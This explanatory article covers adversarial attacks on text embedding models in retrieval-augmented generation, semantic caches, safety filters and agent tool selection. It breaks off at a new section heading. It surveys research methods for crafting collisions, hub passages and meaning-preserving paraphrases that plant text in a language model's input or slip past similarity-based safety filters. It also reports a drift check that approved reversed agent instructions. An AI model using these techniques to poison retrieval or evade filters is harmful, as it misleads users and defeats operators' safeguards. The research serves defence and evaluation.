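# Adversarial attacks on text embedding models in retrieval, caching and safety filters

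## What text embeddings are and which decisions rest on them

A text embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a machine-learning model uses to represent a piece of text. Texts on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so software can compare two texts by comparing their vectors. This takes a few thousand arithmetic operations. Search engines, chatbots, caches and content filters rely on these comparisons. OpenAI, which sells access to embedding models, lists search, clustering, recommendation, anomaly detection and classification among the common uses.

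An adversarial attack on an embedding model exploits the fact that texts with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings, and vice versa. Without changing the model, the attacker writes or alters a text so that its vector is close to those of unrelated texts, or far from those of texts with the same meaning. What the attacker gains depends on how each system uses the vectors.

### From text to vector

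Current embedding models share most of their design. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 is a convenient example because its paper, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), describes each step. Software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, passes these vectors through 24 layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the tokens on both sides of it. The model then averages the token vectors into one, expands that average to 768 numbers, and scales the result to length one, so every text, from a single word to several pages, becomes a point on a sphere of radius one. Gemini Embedding 2, Google's larger proprietary model, also averages its token vectors, and its output has 3,072 numbers (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues,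 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*).

A vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers cannot hold everything in several pages of text. Designers reserve none of those numbers for negation, dates or who did what to whom, so the vector encodes such details only to the extent that training rewarded it.

That training is mostly contrastive, a method that *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the dominant recipe for modern sentence and retrieval models. Each training example holds a query, a "positive" text that belongs with it (a passage that answers it, say) and some "negative" texts that do not. Training adjusts the model so as to pull the query's vector towards the positive and push it away from the negatives. In the form given by Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, the quantity to minimise is

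L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, dᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

where q is the query's vector, d⁺ the positive's, each dᵢ⁻ a negative's, s the similarity score, and τ a small constant called the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.05, the positive scores 0.80 and a single negative scores 0.96. The fraction in the brackets comes to about 0.04 and the loss to 3.24, so training pushes hard to reverse the order. With the two scores swapped, the loss falls to 0.04 and there is almost nothing left to correct.

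So the choice of negatives matters a lot. The simplest source is the other texts in the same training batch, but most of these are about something else and are easy to tell apart from the positive. Developers therefore add "hard negatives", texts that resemble a correct match but aren't one. The model in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), for instance, trains first with negatives from the batch and later with fixed groups of eight candidates instead. If few hard negatives differ from the positive by one decisive word, the loss does little to separate such sentences. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) found, for example, that in FastText, an older model, adding "not" to a sentence moved its vector less than adding an article did.

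The loss also depends on how positives score relative to negatives, so a model can achieve a low loss with positives at 0.9 and negatives at 0.7, or with positives at 0.5 and negatives at 0.3. A score of 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning across models. In a forum post, *After using the text embedding-3-large model*, a user of the vector database Pinecone reported that changing the embedding model lowered all the scores and made the old cut-off useless. This is only one anecdote, but Schechter Vera and colleagues at Google evidently had the same problem in mind, because they added penalties on the scores of positives and hard negatives to calibrate the scores "for threshold-based tasks".

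### Cosine similarity and the dot product

Most systems compute the score s as either a dot product or a cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle θ between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In symbols, q·d = ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, where ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths.

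*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) illustrates the difference with two hand-made vectors, (1, 0) for "cancer therapy" and (0.8, 0.6) for "tumor treatment". Making the second vector five times longer leaves their cosine at 0.8 but raises their dot product from 0.8 to 4. A long vector can therefore have a higher dot product than a shorter one whose direction is a closer match.

In a search, only the lengths of the document vectors have this effect. Feng and Watanabe prove that the query vector's length multiplies every document's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking. A fixed cut-off is more vulnerable, because doubling the query vector's length doubles every dot product and can raise a poor match's score above the cut-off.

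The length of an embedding vector can carry useful information. When Feng and Watanabe fine-tuned an existing retrieval model and let the length of document vectors affect the ranking, its score on BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, rose from 7.4 to 12.7. When they started from a general language model with little training data, the same choice scored 0.1, against 10.4 for cosine. Attackers can also exploit vector length. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attacked nine retrieval models and found the dot-product models more vulnerable. The passages crafted to attack those models had vectors far longer than those of ordinary text.

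According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), systems that supply documents to language models rely predominantly on cosine similarity or something close to it. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 before returning them, and for such vectors cosine similarity and the dot product give the same number.

### The models in use

Some developers offer embedding models only as a paid service, and others publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights has what security researchers call white-box access, and can calculate exactly how a change in a text moves its vector. With a proprietary model, an attacker has only black-box access, and sees at most the vectors or the behaviour of the system that uses them.

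Among the proprietary models, Google's gemini-embedding-001 became generally available in 2025, when it led the main public benchmark with an open model from Alibaba close behind, VentureBeat reported. Its successor, Gemini Embedding 2, followed on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation. Cohere released *Embed 5* on September 30, 2026, in a more accurate version and a cheaper one. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* page still describes the model, released in January 2024, as the company's most capable embedding model.

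Open models have multiplied too. Google released EmbeddingGemma 2 on October 6, 2026 (Dua and Schechter Vera, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026). For text alone it needs only 271 million parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Two more open models followed at the start of December 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Embed comes in sizes of one and eight billion parameters (Oldridge, *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, 2026). The other is OpenEmbed (Xie, *OpenEmbed*, 2026), which, unlike the large firms' models, was released with its training data and code as well as its weights.

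Operators are slow to replace old models because vectors from different models are not normally comparable, so switching means embedding the whole collection again. Cohere says its two versions share one vector space, and NVIDIA says its new model preserves the text vectors of its predecessor, which would let operators avoid this work. Small old models also remain popular. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted more than 300 million downloads of MiniLM-L6, an open model, by February 2025. Attacks on models that no longer lead any benchmark can therefore still matter in practice.

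### Four uses and the decisions they take

The best-studied use is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with the help of documents that a search has placed in its input. Ben-Tov and Sharif set up a typical case with OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, and the seven Harry Potter books. The application split the books into short passages, embedded each one and stored the vectors. When a user asked about Harry, it embedded the question, scored it against the stored vectors and copied the three highest-scoring passages into the language model's input, out of the user's sight. Choosing the k highest-scoring items, here with k = 3, is a ranking decision. The search returns three passages even if none is relevant, and whether it includes a given passage depends on how the other passages score. Some systems then add a reranker, a slower model that processes the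 question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list.

A semantic cache saves money by storing earlier questions with their answers, so the operator does not have to pay for a language model to answer the same question again. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot "How long does delivery take?", the software embeds the question and finds the nearest stored one, perhaps "What are your delivery times?" If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings reaches a fixed threshold, say 0.9, the customer gets the stored answer and the language model never runs. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer, which the cache stores. Reusing an answer is therefore a threshold decision that depends on the absolute score, and no later step checks for mistakes.

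A similarity filter also makes a threshold decision, usually for protection. An email provider might store embeddings of known phishing messages, embed each incoming message and quarantine any whose cosine similarity to a stored example exceeds a set value. The provider could instead train a classifier on embeddings of messages labelled as phishing or ordinary mail. Training computes a weight for each coordinate and a cut-off for the weighted sum. The classifier then judges a new message by which side of the cut-off its sum falls on, regardless of its distance from any particular example. A simpler method, one of the uses on OpenAI's list, is to give a text the label whose own embedding is most similar. This is a ranking decision with k = 1, so it assigns a label even when none fits.

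Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software, use embeddings to choose which tools and stored notes to load. An office agent may have several hundred tools, each with a short description, and more notes from past sessions than its input can hold. When a user asks it to move a meeting, the system embeds the request, ranks the tool descriptions and notes by similarity, and gives the language model the top few of each to choose from. This is again a ranking decision, although some designs add a minimum score. If the calendar tool isn't among the top results, the model can't use it for that request. A badly chosen note can influence everything the agent does next.

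### False matches and missed matches

Whether a system has made an error depends on what it is for. Consider the questions "Which painkillers are safe in pregnancy?" and "Which painkillers are not safe in pregnancy?" A search for medical leaflets should treat them alike, since the same leaflets answer both, but a cache that does so will eventually return the wrong list to a pregnant woman. Two texts are equivalent for a decision when the correct outcome is the same for both, so no single notion of "same meaning" serves every system. Model developers account for this during training. Schechter Vera and colleagues, like Shanbhogue and colleagues, attach a short description of the task to many training texts, so that a text's vector depends partly on its intended use.

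A false match is a pair of texts that score as similar although they differ in the way that matters for the decision. A missed match is a pair that score as different although they are equivalent for the decision. In retrieval, where a question and its answer are never paraphrases of each other, "equivalent" has to mean that the passage belongs with the question. The consequences differ by use:

| Use | Decision | A false match means | A missed match means |
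|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Ranking | An irrelevant or planted passage enters the model's input | The passage with the answer stays out |
| Semantic cache | Threshold | The user gets the answer to another question | The operator pays for an answer already in store |
| Similarity filter | Threshold | The filter stops a harmless text | A prohibited text gets through |
| Classifier on embeddings | Learned boundary | A harmless text falls on the prohibited side | A prohibited text falls on the permitted side |
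| Agent's tools or memories | Ranking | The wrong tool or note enters the model's input | The right one never reaches the model |

Raising the similarity threshold costs the operator of a cache only money, but in a safety filter it lets more prohibited text through.

Sometimes no threshold works at all, as a small example with hand-chosen vectors shows. Suppose a program has to find restatements of the sentence "The bridge is open to lorries", the query, whose vector is (1, 0). "Heavy goods vehicles may cross" is a true paraphrase with almost no words in common, at (0.8, 0.6). "The bridge is not open to lorries" shares every word of the original, and its vector is (0.96, 0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product gives the cosine directly:

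- query and paraphrase: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80
- query and negated sentence: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96

With a threshold of 0.9, the program accepts the negation and rejects the paraphrase, which produces one false match and one missed match. Above 0.96 it accepts neither sentence, and at 0.80 or below it accepts both. No threshold accepts only the paraphrase, because the negation has the higher score. Ranking with k = 1 returns the negation. With k = 2 it returns both sentences, and a reranker or a language model may then be able to tell them apart.

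If someone has labelled the negated sentence as wrong, a classifier can learn to reject it, for example by rejecting every text whose vector (x, y) gives 0.96x + 0.28y above 0.98. The negated sentence scores 1.00 on that sum, the query 0.96 and the paraphrase about 0.94, so the rule rejects only the negation among the three. But it also rejects any other text whose vector lies within about 11 degrees of the negated sentence's vector, including any true paraphrase.

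## When unrelated texts score as similar

Many false matches are accidents in which the embedding model gives almost the same vector to two ordinary texts that differ in one decisive detail, such as a "not" or a dosage. An attacker can also create a false match deliberately by picking a target, such as a question that users are likely to ask, and searching for an unrelated text whose vector lies close to the target's. Some vectors, called hubs, lie close to a great many others, so their texts turn up in searches on all sorts of subjects. Hubs can be accidental or deliberate.

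### Accidents in ordinary text

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check that one agent system runs on rewritten instructions. The check embeds the old and new versions and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarm for any of them. One rewrite, which scored 0.96, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for trial participants with chest tightness. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Even the best threshold, chosen using the correct labels, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

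This happens mostly because of how people write. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's material, a typical reversal shared 72 percent of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement shared only 6 percent. Some other changes were worse than negation. In one of the two test sets, every rewrite that weakened "must" to "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite, and rewrites that changed quantities did almost as badly. Rewrites that dropped a condition scored about the same as faithful ones.

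Embedding models also handle numbers poorly in search. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers, one naming a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. On average, the models ranked the right answer first 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Models built on large language models did somewhat better (56 percent), and the best single result was 74 percent, on decimals such as 0.5. On four-digit whole numbers, the average was 50 percent.

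Models differ in which details they lose. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) compared a faithful paraphrase with a minimally changed sentence of different meaning. MiniLM scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original every time when the change was a negation, but never when it concerned duration, motion, location or who performed the action. These were template sentences, and other models fail on negation in longer ones. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

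Some embedding models do encode negation, but in ordinary use wording affects the similarity score far more. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest models scored the paraphrase higher in 79 to 90 percent of pairings. Keuren and colleagues also found that a Dutch model, GroNLP, separated inserted negations from inserted articles almost perfectly on short descriptions of skills. But when Frias put the best-scoring model into the agent system's check, accuracy on separately written examples was no better than chance. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition and a single author, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

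### Are false matches unavoidable?

A common argument says that better models cannot solve the problem:

1. There are unlimited texts but a vector has a fixed size, so different texts must end up in the same region of the sphere.
2. Training rewards a model for ignoring most differences between texts, so texts in the same region will often differ in ways that matter.
3. Therefore every embedding model has false matches, and an attacker can find harmful ones.

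Given an endless supply of texts, an embedding model must eventually match unrelated ones. With 768 numbers per vector and a similarity threshold of 0.9, two texts that don't match must have vectors at least √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45 apart, and only finitely many points on a sphere can keep that distance from one another. However, the vectors that score 0.9 or more with a given vector cover less than one part in 10²⁷⁶ of the sphere, so there is room for at least 10²⁷⁶ texts of which no two match, far more than people will ever write. When two unrelated ordinary sentences match, the cause is therefore where the model put their vectors, not a lack of space on the sphere.

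Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a sharper limit, which concerns groups of documents. Suppose a collection holds n documents, and for every possible group of k there must be some query that returns exactly that group, with each member scoring at least 2γ above every outsider. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

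d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. The proof is short. Two queries that return different groups must have vectors at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the query vectors don't overlap, and a slightly enlarged unit ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. With a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, groups of ten require at least 52 dimensions and groups of a thousand at least 3,296, which is more than the 3,072 of Gemini Embedding 2.

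Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short documents describing what people like. Its queries are as simple as "who likes apples?", and each query has two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the correct documents into their first hundred results.

The theorem applies when a search must be able to return every combination of documents without mistakes, and few real searches need that. It doesn't show that embeddings must confuse any particular pair of texts, and, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't identify which combinations will fail. It also doesn't explain most of the failures on LIMIT, because a version with only 46 documents fits into 12 dimensions, and the models failed on that version too despite having hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

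Two later papers suggest that dimension is not the main obstacle. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for nearly the largest score gap that any number of dimensions could give. For small groups, this number grows very slowly, since squaring the size of the collection only doubles it. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept existing models' document vectors fixed and computed the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal query vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents, while the models' own query vectors rarely reached 50 percent, even after further training. The space is therefore adequate, but the models have not learned to use it, and adding dimensions would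 not fix that by itself.

The argument now depends mainly on the second premise, about training. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* by adding hard negatives that ordinary training lacks. These were sentences with a negation inserted or with roles swapped, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The extra training lowered the scores of negated sentences, but the gains for swapped roles were less clear. General search quality fell by 8 to 9 percent on three small models and by 40 percent on a larger one.

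Ralev and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between two demands on a single vector. For topical search, a sentence's vector should stay close to the vectors of the things it mentions. This makes it resemble their sum, which is the same in any order. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because both versions of each model had the same training time, and some of the loss may reflect less time on ordinary examples. Some models also did well on Frias's matched pairs, so topical training doesn't erase every distinction. The second premise is therefore a tendency whose strength varies from model to model.

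Even if both premises are true, it follows only that false matches exist, so the conclusion goes too far. Only testing can show whether an attacker, with the access and time available, can find a matching text that also does some harm.

### Finding a match on purpose

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, were the first to study this problem across a range of language models. They defined a semantic collision as an unrelated text that a model treats as equivalent to a given one. They called this the inverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a tiny change to an input produces a very different output. With white-box access to the models, they produced collisions for paraphrase detection, document ranking, reply suggestion and the selection of summary sentences.

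Only the reply model compared separate embeddings directly. It embedded a conversation and 20 candidate replies, then chose the reply with the highest score. Unrelated text ranked first in 99.8 percent of cases when it could be gibberish, and in 86 percent when Song and colleagues constrained it to read like natural language. The paraphrase and document models, which read both texts together as a reranker does, were also vulnerable. Inserting a collision into irrelevant news articles moved almost half of them from around 950th place into the top ten.

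These models are now outdated, but one limit that Song and colleagues found still applies. Collisions often worked on a second model if both had started from the same pretrained network, with 71 to 77 percent of the gibberish replies carrying over between two such models. In the paraphrase task, no collisions carried over from BERT to RoBERTa, which were pretrained separately.

A search over words can build up a match from many small gains, because replacing one word usually moves a text's vector only a little and the new similarity score shows whether the replacement helped. Random guessing would fail, since in 768 dimensions fewer than one direction in 10⁴⁸ has a cosine similarity of even 0.5 with a given vector. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 10⁸⁹ sequences, and any sequence whose vector falls within the right region will work.

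Almost all of those sequences are nonsense, which helps the attacker. Training compares ordinary texts with other ordinary texts, so the loss doesn't determine where the model should place a jumble of words in the embedding space, but the model still produces an embedding for it.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026), in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, measured how often such nonsense retrieves the same first result as a real query. For each of many ordinary queries, they found a visibly meaningless string with a similar embedding, without consulting the collection to be searched. The table gives the percentage of strings whose first result matched the original query's, for three open embedding models.

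| Task and benchmark | BGE-base | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Jina v5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants (CLINC150) | 89.1 | 82.7 | 90.1 |
| Choosing a tool (API-Bank) | 69.1 | 90.8 | 81.0 |
| Finding a past conversation (LongMemEval) | 62.2 | 37.7 | 62.7 |
| Finding scientific evidence (SciFact) | 53.0 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Finding medical documents (NFCorpus) | 30.3 | 39.6 | 44.4 |

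Random strings almost never gave the same result as the query, so the agreement isn't luck. As in 2020, strings made for one model worked poorly on independently trained models. Agreement ranged from 30 to 91 percent, too widely for a single figure to describe the risk. It was highest when the task was to choose a user intent or a tool, and much lower in some document and conversation searches.

Geometry explains part of this. If c is the cosine similarity between the query's vector and the string's, then replacing the query with the string cannot change any document's score by more than √(2 − 2c). For BGE-base on CLINC150, c averaged 0.85, which gives a maximum change of 0.54. The top result is certain to stay first only if it leads by twice that, about 1.09. Leads in real searches are far smaller, so this guarantee is much too weak to account for 89 percent agreement. Gupta and colleagues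 found that in 80 percent of these cases the string scored lower than the query did with the query's top result, yet that result usually stayed first. The other documents' scores must have fallen as well. A general drop in scores can leave the ranking unchanged but might still change a decision based on a threshold.

A query that an input filter classifies as harmless noise based on its wording may therefore still retrieve content the filter is meant to withhold.

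### Hubs and uneven spread

An attacker could influence many searches with a single text if that text is a hub, meaning that it appears among the top results for many queries. Radovanović and colleagues described hubs in 2010, according to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which presents a tool for finding them. The usual way to measure hubs is to run many queries and count how often each document appears among the top k results.

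*HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, and retrieved ten results for each query. That makes 69,800 places, so at least 30 percent of the passages could not appear even if none appeared twice. With one experimental model, 97 percent never appeared. About 2,550 passages filled all the places, appearing 27 times each on average. This case is extreme and comes from a design that the paper criticises, but no attacker was involved.

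Hubs come from the middle of a collection. Let μ be the average of all its vectors, each of length one. The average cosine similarity between two members picked at random is ‖μ‖², the square of μ's length. A vector that points in the same direction as μ has a higher average similarity to the members, ‖μ‖. If ‖μ‖ is 0.5, two random members average 0.25 and the central vector averages 0.5 with all of them. A document that answers the query may still score higher than the central vector, but the thousands that don't are at a clear disadvantage. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* found that this imbalance grows with the number of dimensions. One reason is that the scores of unrelated texts then bunch together, so a small general advantage is enough to outscore most of them.

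Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that real collections have almost no vectors near their average, and that the same is true of clusters of related texts within them. A vector placed in such a gap has few competitors, and the ones they placed there appeared in the results of most queries. To place a vector directly, an attacker needs write access to the database or an operator who imports other people's embeddings. An attacker who can only submit text must find words that the model maps to the right place, which is harder. Hubs can be made deliberately, at least for images. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a single crafted item ranked first for 84 percent of the test queries in a search for images by text.

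The length of μ also measures anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in some directions more than others. If the vectors were spread evenly over the sphere, μ would be close to zero, but in many models they cluster in a cone. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found that even the average similarity between single tokens, taken over a model's whole vocabulary, was nonzero in most of the embedding models it examined.

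False matches are easier to produce when embeddings crowd into a narrow cone. Unrelated texts start with higher similarity scores, so a crafted text needs a smaller increase to pass a fixed threshold. The cone also favours hubs, which are documents that rank highly for many unrelated queries. When most queries have a component along the cone's shared direction, a document with an unusually large component along it gets a higher score on nearly every query, whatever the subject.

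How much this matters today depends on the model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models and found that those fine-tuned for search, which operators mostly use, spread their vectors fairly evenly. Contrastive training encourages this by pushing the vectors of unrelated texts apart. But *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) examined 38 models from a public leaderboard, some of which had ‖μ‖ of 0.5 or more. Subtracting a single shared direction gave those models a small but reliable improvement on ordinary tasks, while removing all the unevenness made every model in the test worse, so some of the unevenness evidently carries information that the models need.

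## When texts with the same meaning score as different

To cause a missed match, an attacker starts with a text that the system handles correctly, such as a copied essay that a plagiarism filter would catch or a message that a moderation filter would block, and rewrites it until its score drops below the threshold or it falls out of the top k results. The new text must still serve its purpose. A copied essay, for example, must still be good enough to hand in. This makes a missed match more demanding than a false match, for which the attacker can use any text whose vector lands in the right place, even nonsense.

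The attacker wants to change an original text x into a text x′ that deserves the same decision as x but gets a different one. Whether an attack has succeeded therefore depends on who judges that the two texts deserve the same decision.

### Who judges that the meaning is the same

People are the obvious judges of whether an altered text keeps its meaning, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often have them check only a sample. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) altered reviews to fool classifiers, had two annotators read a small sample, and used an embedding model to score how similar each altered review was to its original. Methods that fooled the classifier more often tended to produce lower-quality texts. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how well the altered texts kept their meaning.

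Researchers can use a second model to judge whether each text keeps the original meaning, but they have to choose a pass mark. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, set theirs by using P-SP, an embedding model trained on paraphrases, to compare different English translations of the same foreign novels. Matching paragraphs scored 0.76 on average and random paragraphs from the same book 0.09, so the researchers treated rewrites above 0.76 as keeping the meaning. This is a sensible standard for prose, but an embedding model used as a judge can make the mistakes described in the previous section, where reversed instructions often scored as high as faithful ones. Krishna and colleagues also asked people to rate some of the rewrites.

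The third option is to test whether the new text has the same relevant effect as the original. For example, if training a model on reworded exam questions raises its score on the exam, the rewording preserved what the exam's owner wanted to keep out of the training data. This test is closest to the definition of equivalence used here, but its result holds only for the task tested.

Suppose a company handbook says "Staff who joined before 2020 may carry over ten days of leave."

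- A Spanish translation keeps the whole meaning. A plagiarism filter should treat the two as equivalent, but a search tool for people who read only English should not.
- The summary "Some staff may carry over leave" belongs in the results of a search for leave policies, but it can't answer the question "How many days?"
- "Staff may carry over ten days of leave" drops a qualifier. It is still a copy for the purpose of finding plagiarism, but it would mislead anyone who joined in 2021.

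A low similarity score for the third sentence is therefore an error in a plagiarism filter but correct in a system that answers staff questions. *ARB* (2026) describes a test set that treats translations, summaries and paraphrases of ChatGPT's answers as having the same content. Trained detectors of AI-written text lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on it. Grouping the three makes sense for testing these detectors, because the text is still machine-written after any of these changes. It would be wrong for testing whether a system gets the leave policy right.

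### Where two models disagree about meaning

Attackers can also use a second model to choose their rewrites. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) attacked FinBERT and FinGPT, which label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4o paraphrased each sentence, and the method favoured paraphrases that were close to the original by GPT-4o's measure but far from it in the target model's embedding space. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a review by tommijohnsen, reports the results of the 2026 journal version. On paraphrased sentences from its training dataset, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2 to 71.0 percent, and FinGPT's fell from 99.2 to 78.5 percent. On two other datasets, about half of FinBERT's labels changed.

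GPT-4o also checked that each paraphrase kept the original sentiment, so these figures depend partly on its judgement. One example paraphrase in the review gives two profit amounts but omits the ten percent rise between them. A reader can work out the percentage, so the sentence should keep its label, but the review is not quite right to call this "identical information".

Many of the errors came from single words. FinBERT associated "fell" with bad news even when it was a loss that fell. It also makes the opposite error, giving the same label to sentences with different meanings. In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) replaced terms such as "profit" with opposites such as "loss" and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. FinBERT kept its original label in 90.85 percent of cases.

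In June 2026, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, gave this kind of attack a mathematical form. It involves a target model M, which the attacker wants to fool, and a proxy model P, which measures meaning. If e_M(x) and e_P(x) are the vectors that the two models give to a text x, the attacker's problem is to

maximise ‖e_M(x′) − e_M(x)‖ subject to ‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η

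where η is the budget, the largest change in meaning that the proxy may register. The proxy's vectors have length one, so a budget of 0.1 means a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 0.1²/2 = 0.995.

Text changes in jumps, which rules out calculus. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore assume that a list of q numbers, u, can describe small rewordings of x, with u = 0 for the original, and that both embeddings change smoothly with u. For small u, the target's vector moves by J_M u and the proxy's by J_P u, where the matrices J_M and J_P hold the rates of change. With A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P, the squared distances are uᵀAu and uᵀBu, and the problem becomes

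maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η²

At the maximum, the attacker has spent the whole budget and the gradients of the two expressions are parallel, so

A u = λ B u

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which becomes an ordinary one when B is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives a squared target displacement of λη². The attacker's best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which gives a displacement of η√λ_max.

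Take A = diag(1, 1) and B = diag(1, 0.04), so that there are two kinds of rewording. The target responds equally to both, but the proxy responds to the second kind only a fifth as strongly, since √0.04 = 0.2. The eigenvalues are 1/1 = 1 and 1/0.04 = 25. With a budget of 0.1:

- Rewording of the first kind can go as far as u = (0.1, 0), which moves the target's vector by 0.1.
- Rewording of the second kind can go as far as u = (0, 0.5), because the proxy registers only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The target's vector moves by 0.5, which equals 0.1 × √25.

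If the target's vectors also had length one, a distance of 0.5 would mean a cosine similarity of 0.875. Two texts that the proxy scores at 0.995 would then not match in a system with a threshold of 0.9. If the second kind of rewording didn't change the proxy's vectors at all, the linear model would put no limit on how far it could move the target's vectors.

A large displacement doesn't always change a classifier's decision. Suppose the classifier computes wᵀe_M(x) + b, where w has length one, and chooses the label by whether the result is positive or negative. Only movement along w matters. Within the budget, the furthest that the result can move is η√Σ, where

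Σ = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w ≤ λ_max

To change the label of a text at distance γ from the decision boundary, an attacker needs a budget above γ/√Σ. In the example, let J_M be the identity matrix and γ be 0.3. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has Σ = 1, so the attacker needs a budget above 0.3. A classifier that uses only the second has Σ = 25, so a budget just above 0.06 is enough.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, with MiniLM-L6 as the proxy and 190 sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly. They estimated the matrices first by gradually blending words into other words, then from real paraphrases made with Leippold and Can Turetken's method. λ_max was typically about 110 times Σ with blended words and 30 times with paraphrases. Most of the possible movement in FinBERT's embedding space therefore had little effect on the label, so λ_max alone greatly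 overstates the danger to this classifier.

The predicted budget γ/√Σ ranked sentences well by vulnerability. In pairs where a paraphrase within a typical budget had changed one sentence's label but not the other's, it identified the vulnerable sentence 91 percent of the time. It was much worse at predicting how many attacks would work. Under the linear model, up to 97 percent of the sentences were vulnerable, but real paraphrases within the tested budgets changed the label of only 39 percent.

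Part of the gap comes from treating text as continuous. On the paper's scale, the linear approximation was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03, but no real paraphrase was closer to its original than 0.25. The best direction may also not correspond to any real sentence. The rest of the gap comes from limited searching. Trying four paraphrases per sentence changed 11 percent of labels, and trying 25 changed 31 percent. If the proxy is right about the meaning, a paraphrase that changes the label proves that the sentence is vulnerable, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it isn't. The number of paraphrases needed to cover all the nearby rewordings grows exponentially with q.

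The eigenvalue also measures only how much the two models disagree, and either may be wrong. A rewording that barely changes the proxy's embedding may still change the meaning, in which case the target is right to separate the two texts. MiniLM, the proxy in this test, missed several kinds of change in the template sentences described earlier. An engineer could use γ/√Σ to decide which texts to check first, but would still need a person's judgment or results on a task to determine whether the meaning had changed.

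### Filters that look for copies

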